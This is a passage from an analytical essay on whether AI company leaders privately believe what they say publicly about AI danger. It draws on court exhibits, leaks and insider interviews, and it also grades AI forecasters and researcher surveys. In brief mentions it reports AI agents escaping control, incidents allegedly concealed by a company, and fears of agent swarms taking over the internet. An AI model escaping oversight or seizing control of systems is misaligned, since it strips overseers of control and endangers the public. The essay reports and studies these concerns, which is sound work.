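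All of them knew the public was reading. Two messages in Anthropic's internal chat are better, though limited, evidence of private opinion. According to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*, which relays New York Times reporting, one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and another replied that this was a good thing.

Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to reply, so the replies can't show how common his view is. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) says that many, but not all, AI researchers share his concerns or a version of them.

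The personal blog paddo quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blog is a poor source for the quotation, since it misreported Hubinger's dates, but the quotation is consistent with the essay Amodei published four days after the resignation.

### "From Inside" and the problem of who agrees to talk

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motives of AI systems, later released a series of filmed interviews called "From Inside". It had recorded 22 and at first published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Irving gave his coin-toss estimate of extinction there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems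 despite safety risk*. His figure is in line with a large anonymous survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was also 10%, though for a somewhat broader outcome.

Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, so the series does little to confirm what Coxon said about that company.

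Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said that viewers should definitely distrust her because the laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her warning is fair, but her pay gives her more reason to play down the danger than to exaggerate it, unless she thinks that frightening people helps sell the product.

The interviews show that some well-informed employees are very worried. They provide much less evidence about chief executives, who may sincerely be less worried than their safety teams.

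An anonymous survey would reach people who don't want to be filmed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report problems, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take one. The group promises a report but says it will not compare or rank the companies, so the results could show how worried employees are but not whose leaders understate the danger. A direct test would be to ask executives for their probabilities in confidence and compare the answers with what they said in interviews in the same months. But there are so few of these executives that it would be hard to keep them anonymous.

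### What the companies plan for

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reposts the Axios article.

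Amodei had said nearly the same thing in public a month earlier. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not* quotes his worry that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His private forecast covered the same period and roughly the same disaster. Both forecasts may be wrong, and Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Preparing for a disaster is also weak evidence of expecting one, since armies and large companies do it routinely. None of this planning concerned extinction, so it isn't evidence of what executives privately think about that risk.

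A second Axios report, which Wright summarises, drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that their companies' unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning the race. That same month, after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei had promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure. His staff doubted his priorities, but they didn't report that he privately thought the danger was larger or smaller than he said. Other employees were sure that people would always be able to control the models.

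Some private opinions would be much more damaging to reveal than fear of AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, described one man who thought superintelligent machines deserved the future more than humans do. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she didn't think this belief was common in the laboratories. Anyone running a company would keep quiet about such a view, and an outsider who asked only for their p(doom) would miss it.

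### What came out in court

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed the company's non-profit mission. The case went to trial in California in April 2026, and the jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The lawsuit made public years of private emails, texts and journals that the writers mostly didn't expect strangers to read.

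The trial was a poor place to learn what anyone privately thinks about extinction. Musk's lawyer told the judge that "we could all die" because of AI, and she refused to let the jury hear such statements (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). Each side's lawyers also chose passages that would embarrass the other side. Even so, several exhibits and some testimony can be compared with what the same people or their companies said in public around the same time.

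| Who and when | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Told Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so someone other than Google should build it first | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI co-founder, early 2016 | Expected OpenAI to share less of its science as AI got closer | OpenAI strongly encourages its researchers to publish |
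| Brockman, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm | Wondered what would take him to $1 billion | OpenAI is free of any need to make money |
| Musk, March 2023 | Registered his own AI company | Signed a letter asking for a six-month pause |
| Altman, 2023 | Told a colleague that a model could skip a safety review | OpenAI tests every new system extensively |

Altman's 2015 email fits his essay of the same year. He gave both the danger and the race against Google as reasons to build, so his early warnings don't look like a performance for the public. But he was already using the race argument before OpenAI existed.

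Sutskever's email shows the clearest gap between what leaders said about danger in public and in private. He argued that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group build the unsafe kind. He still thought openness was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed with him. So OpenAI's founders were more worried about openness than their launch announcement suggested. The email supports Coxon's description of how leaders talk, although it is ten years old.

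AFP's *Potential spy, Altman striking back* (2026) quotes passages from Brockman's journals about money and about a plan to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman told the court that he wasn't ashamed of anything in them. The journals are good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but wanting a billion dollars is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous.

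Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote privately that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Microsoft later invested billions in OpenAI and advertised their joint pursuit of AGI. Scott may have changed his mind by then, and his remark was about timing rather than danger, but critics who suspect AI companies of hype can reasonably cite it.

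The testimony against Altman is about carefulness. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that he had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Her account doesn't prove that Altman misled the Senate when he described the company's testing, because OpenAI could have tested the model thoroughly without sending it to the board. But it gives outsiders a reason to want proof when he describes OpenAI's safety procedures. Murati now runs a rival company, but she would have risked a perjury charge by lying.

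Musk seems less worried in his behaviour than in his speeches. He wanted rivals to pause for six months while he started his own company, which may have been because he was afraid of AI or because he was behind. Years ago, an OpenAI intern, Joshua Achiam, reportedly challenged Musk over AI safety at a company meeting, and Musk called him a "jackass". According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, colleagues then gave Achiam a trophy of a golden donkey's backside, and one of those behind it was Dario Amodei, who led a safety team there at the time. It is a small thing, but Amodei was siding with caution in a joke not meant for the public, years before he had Anthropic to promote.

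Some evidence of concealment comes from outside the trial. NPR reports that independent researchers found further incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped control, and that the researchers say the company knew about these and kept quiet. If so, OpenAI was understating its problems to the public, whatever its executives believed about the distant future.

### Laws they asked for and laws they fought

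In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

The two positions are compatible, although critics treated them as hypocrisy. Altman wanted licences only above some level of capability, and a model from 2020 would presumably have fallen below it. He could sincerely fear future systems and still think the EU was regulating the wrong ones.

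California's SB 1047 is harder to explain this way. The 2024 bill would have made developers of the most expensive models, roughly those Altman had wanted the government to license, test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would also have applied to xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter in favour, some against their employer's position. The governor vetoed the bill.

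OpenAI's opposition shows that a company's general call for regulation doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to an actual bill, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought of the danger. Musk and Anthropic acted more consistently with their calls for regulation than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national rules deserves the same caution. Axios reported that company executives knew regulation had no chance of passing then, and were concentrating on educating members of Congress in order to shape whatever laws followed a disaster. A company risks little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to get. American lobbying disclosures don't help much, because they list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not which side it took. Political donations are more revealing. Brockman was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a political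 fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

Sacks and Irving agree on almost nothing else, but both say the companies don't need a law to slow down. Sacks, who opposes regulation, accused the companies of pretending they need permission. He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far slowing down is a pure coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

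### Contracts that kept people quiet

Until 2024, silence from former OpenAI employees was almost useless as evidence of what they thought. In May of that year, Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

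In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

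A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their own managers, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. It would probably not have protected Coxon, a pretraining researcher who went to the public.

People now speak more freely, as the replies to Coxon show, but they still have jobs and shares to lose. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and felt "forced" to do so, which suggests that it wasn't simply punishing dissent. He also describes the resignation that week of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches. Robinson left because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His testimony is useful because he isn't especially worried about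 extinction, so that fear doesn't explain his complaint.

All these pressures make the public record less alarming than it would otherwise be. For example, a contract that forbids criticizing a company silences people who think it is reckless but not those who think it is doing fine.

### Which way the distortion runs

The evidence points towards Anthropic understating its fears in public. Coxon, Hubinger and the internal chat all suggest that staff were more afraid than the company's usual public language implied, and no comparable evidence shows its leaders laughing at the danger in private. However, Coxon's account of executives rests on his word alone. The gap between private and public views also narrowed sharply in September 2026, when Amodei publicly voiced many of these fears.

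At OpenAI, by contrast, Murati's testimony, the unreported incidents and Robinson's resignation suggest that the company has been less careful than it sounds. It is unclear whether Altman is more frightened than he says in public. He sounded much more alarmed in autumn 2026 than in mid-2025. He may have hidden his fears at first, or events may have changed his mind, and the court papers are too old to show which.

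Musk has been publicly alarmed about AI for longer than most AI leaders, but his actions have only partly matched his words. He backed SB 1047 against his own company's interests, but he had founded that company in the same month he called for a pause in advanced AI development.

Nearly all the witnesses and documents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so there is little evidence for checking whether Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun say in private what they say in public. They may believe exactly what they say, but what has leaked so far from those three companies makes Huang's charge of ulterior motives harder to believe.

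## How well AI leaders have predicted

A sincere leader may still be a poor judge of AI. His track record, one of Goldman's sources of evidence, can help show whether his judgment is good. AI leaders have made plenty of predictions, but many are too vague to check. Most of the checkable ones are about how fast AI will improve, not how dangerous it will be.

### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction needs an outcome, a date and a probability before anyone can score it properly. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The date is clear enough, but people could disagree about whether a system had matched a Nobel Prize winner, and "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. Redwood Research's *What's up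 with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition of the outcome and gives it a probability of about 6%.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Anthropic gave no number, so suppose it had said 60%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Anthropic scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and the 6% forecast scores (0.06 − 0)² = 0.004. If it does arrive, Anthropic scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the 6% forecast scores (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88.

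The Brier score squares each forecast's error, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 if he says so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), and 0.30 if he claims to be certain, where lower is better. A bad forecaster can be lucky once, so an average over many forecasts is much better evidence than a single score, but AI leaders rarely attach probabilities to enough predictions to calculate an average.

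### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Even when forecasters gave no probabilities, researchers can still compare the dates they gave. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common. Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. In both groups, about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away (21 by experts and 13 by non-experts). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from earlier predictions that had failed. They also tested a popular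 joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The joke was wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data never recorded who was an expert. The study apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their predicted date, and one of the column's labels was "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

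Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differed a good deal, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who worked on AGI tended to expect it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

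The wide disagreement doesn't depend on the spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that if predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, though the spread of dates may still be informative. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence of inaccuracy. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away won't be wrong until 2030, even if many people said the same in 1960.

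Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts, which the error doesn't affect. Earlier research had found that experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems without feedback, and predicting the arrival of human-level AI is an extreme example. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines five predictions. Its abstract reports that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than experts' unaided judgement.

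### Individual records

The table gives some predictions by people who are worried about AI and by people who are not.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | People "should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning will outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive by then |
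| Brooks, 2018 | AI's "next big thing" will emerge, based on work already published | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis that take people wherever they like in a major US city | Before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar by the end of 2024 |
| LeCun, 2022 | However powerful, a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Never | Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly |
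| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense |
| Marcus, 2025 | No single system will solve more than four tasks on an agreed list | End of 2025 | Correct |

Taylor supplied the last three verdicts.

Brooks has tracked his predictions unusually carefully. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he concludes that they held up pretty well. He thinks he was a little too optimistic about the pace of progress, although many readers in 2018 probably found him very pessimistic. He predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of American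 car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He guessed that a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house by about 2025, but none has. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more predictions ahead of time, so all those dated before 2030 have been decided.

Brooks's success is less impressive than it looks because many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and these count as correct even if it never happens. He gave no probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score for him, and he scores the predictions himself. He does acknowledge that he was lucky with the date of the next big thing in AI and that he had no idea it would be language models.

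Brooks's most doubtful verdict is on taxis. He put Waymo's San Francisco service in a new category, for achievements that resemble something he had said would take longer but aren't what the companies originally promised. He has a good reason, since Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, many stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for a person to tell them what to do. But a passenger who has crossed the city without a driver would probably say that Brooks was wrong by eight years. When he judged a different prediction, about driverless taxis in 50 cities, he counted services with remote staff. If he applied the same rule to San Francisco, his prediction for that city would fail.

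Musk's record on self-driving cars is much worse. In 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. According to Brooks, Tesla's service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. That October Musk said it would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he had cut the target to 60. He also wanted to open in six other cities by the end of the year but opened in none. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 that have fallen due has come true.

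Musk also said in 2025 that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and would otherwise come in 2026 "for sure". In November 2026 he announced that it had arrived. He was in effect declaring his own prediction correct, so someone else should judge whether it was.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists combined a claim about software with a claim about jobs. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about software, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which would have left hospitals short of doctors. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals can be slow to adopt software even when it works. Hinton knew a great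 deal about image recognition and much less about hospitals, so the mistake fits Ballantyne's warning about experts who make judgements outside their field.

LeCun made his prediction about the table in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that not even a future "GPT-5000" would learn this from text. The prediction should have said what would count as understanding physics, because one could otherwise defend it by replying that chatbots only repeat what people have written. His broader claim, that language models are not a path to human-like intelligence, has no date and no agreed test, so nobody can score it yet. Brooks's results on robots support LeCun's view that physical skill is much harder for AI than exams are.

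The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, has a similarly mixed record. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title now looks wrong, although the essay's complaint that such systems are unreliable still has some force. His 2025 prediction was much better because it had a number, a deadline and a list of tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet. Taylor found that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

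Amodei's prediction about code had a date and a percentage, but he didn't say whose code he meant or whether 90% referred to lines typed or work done. Taylor thinks lines of code are the wrong measure. Amodei was probably right about the direction but wrong about the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that when Anthropic surveyed its own staff, the coding speedup they attributed to AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The staff probably overestimate the speedup. A separate study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low.

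### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a story, which makes it hard to score as a forecast. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They thought specific hypotheses were useful even if each one was unlikely. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

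The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. When each prediction is counted separately, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which the group considers less informative than what the systems can do.

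One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. The story predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The authors' revenue forecast was closer. They predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate the lead at two months at most.

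In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that they had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. This removed one of their least accurate predictions, so the increase partly reflects a change in which predictions they counted.

They say their biggest error was expecting the public to care more about AI. The survey they had chosen shows no increase at all. Their story for mid-2026 also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, but they see no sign of this.

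Kokotajlo's earlier forecast went wrong in a similar way. His 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says he got nearly all of it right. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had expected it in 2025, and the US restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he had predicted. But the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. These are only two forecasts, and friendly judges graded both. Still, Kokotajlo seems to have been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how people and governments would use it or react to it.

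He also revises his forecasts often. They moved later during 2025, and then in April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters respond to new evidence, but a fair score has to use each forecast as it stood at the time.

### Why remembered predictions mislead

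The predictions in the table are not a random sample. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because he is famous and was wrong, and Kokotajlo's blog post because an unknown writer got most of it right. If 100 commentators each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right, and people might well hear only about those three.

Forecasters also choose which predictions to make. In 2018, Brooks nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he had no expertise in the subject, and his record is better as a result. That was sensible, but his score therefore covers only questions he felt able to answer.

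Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found that one was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own from 2023, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle. These results don't show that predictions about AI usually overestimate it, because, as Taylor warns, people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make striking short-term predictions, while those who expect little often say nothing. A list like hers can also miss sceptics' mistakes, because a claim that AI will never do something may have no deadline.

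A complete and public set of records would remove some of this bias, but it could also lead forecasters to defer to one another too soon. The philosopher Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, built a computer model of scientists estimating how often an unfair coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin and can see how well the others have predicted past tosses. In one version, the scientists rate one another but form beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt the views of those with the best records. The second group formed less accurate beliefs and was worse at recognising its real experts, because its members settled too early on the opinions of a few people. AI forecasters may run a similar risk. Kokotajlo, for example, bases his estimate of how fast AI is speeding up coding partly on the views of Lifland and another researcher he respects.

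### What a record says about danger

Most of these predictions aren't about danger. The obvious way to test a prediction about danger is to wait. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 0.1%. A listener starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right, and ten years pass without a catastrophe.

- chance of a quiet decade if the first forecaster is right: 0.9
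- chance of a quiet decade if the second is right: 0.999
- likelihood ratio: 0.9 ÷ 0.999 = 0.90

The odds move from 1:1 to 0.90:1, so the probability that the calmer forecaster was right rises only from 50% to 53%. Both forecasters would have excellent Brier scores, 0.01 and 0.000001. If each gave the same figure for every decade, the listener would need about 280 quiet years to be 95% sure that the calmer one was right.

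A forecast about capability can be far more informative. If one person gives AI a 90% chance of passing some test by December and another gives it 10%, the result will favor one of them by a likelihood ratio of 9. A listener who began with 50% confidence in each forecaster would then have 90% confidence in the one it favored. Researchers could set a dozen such tests a year.

A catastrophe would give a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the worried forecaster (0.1 ÷ 0.001), much larger than the ratio from a quiet decade. But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it, so anyone who checks a prediction of extinction will find that it hasn't come true, whether the risk was tiny or large.

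Warnings can also prevent the events they describe. If Amodei persuades developers to slow down and nothing terrible happens, critics will say he was wrong, and he will say the slowdown worked. The *AI 2027* capability forecasts have a similar problem. Since August, they have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, so that assumption may already be false. If the predicted systems come late, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

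Sarma and colleagues note that even forecasts of AGI lack a body of settled cases for checking a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts of existential catastrophe have no settled cases at all. Alignment is almost as hard to grade. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the grading in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* could cover benchmarks and revenue but not whether a model was aligned, at least until something goes wrong.

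### Whether skill carries over

Some of the skill in predicting AI progress should carry over to judging its danger. The danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes, so someone who has judged that well deserves more trust on Carlsmith's first premise. Habits such as stating numbers and admitting mistakes probably help with any forecast. And someone who is calm because language models are limited, as LeCun partly is, should become less calm each time AI overcomes one of those limits.

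But the first premise is a small part of the disagreement, and several of the later ones depend on how companies, governments and the public behave. Kokotajlo's misses on propaganda, China and public concern, along with Hinton's mistake about radiologists, suggest that someone who is good at forecasting capabilities can be only average at predicting how people will react.

People can also interpret the same progress differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than others did. But it notes that someone could expect scores to rise quickly and still think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards such AI. Two people could therefore have the same record of predicting benchmark scores and still disagree about the danger.

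Smaller disasters are the best available test of whether anyone can predict harm from AI. Taylor quotes an early attempt by Brundage, who wrote in 2025 that AI able to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. She marked this as probably false, but it is hard to check because he predicted an ability to cause harm, which could exist for years before anyone used it. Hinton's "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027 and Amodei's swarm of agents within a year are easier to check, because a collapse of global payments would be hard to miss. However, neither man gave a probability. If no such disaster happens by the end of 2027, Hinton can reply that he only said it "may" happen. Had he said 60%, his Brier score would then be 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

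## What surveys of AI researchers show

Few AI leaders have made enough checkable predictions for anyone to rank their judgement, and nobody has a record on existential catastrophe. An outsider can also look at what AI researchers think as a group, since several organisations have surveyed hundreds or thousands of them. A common headline in 2026 was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question behind it covered more than extinction, and nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer.

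### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, before the Hugging Face hack, the pauses and Coxon's resignation.

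In the most quoted question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents one of two variants. One covered the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the other limited the question to the next 100 years. Across the 1,489 answers to all three questions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

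Respondents also estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI has an even chance by | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5%, for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 (reports differ) | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
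| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

(AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. That can't be right, because its own 2023 round was much larger.)

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small change in opinion can double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers, and hardly anyone says 7%. Once the share who say 10% or more passes one half, the median moves from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts had reported that between a third and a half of the 2023 respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question, and a year later the pooled share was 51%.

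People who quote the survey often change the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep developing it, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He left out disempowerment and added the condition about continued development. Newspapers had also left out disempowerment in January 2024, when Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* found many headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

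Nobody knows how the 10% divides between the two outcomes, as Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. She chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. But some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and she thinks the share who meant literal extinction may be low. The survey therefore gives no median for extinction alone, though that median should be no higher than 10%.

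### The dispute of 2016

Researchers were arguing about what such surveys prove before AI Impacts published its first one. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled several groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of AI to a wide audience. The median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years, and put the chance that it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

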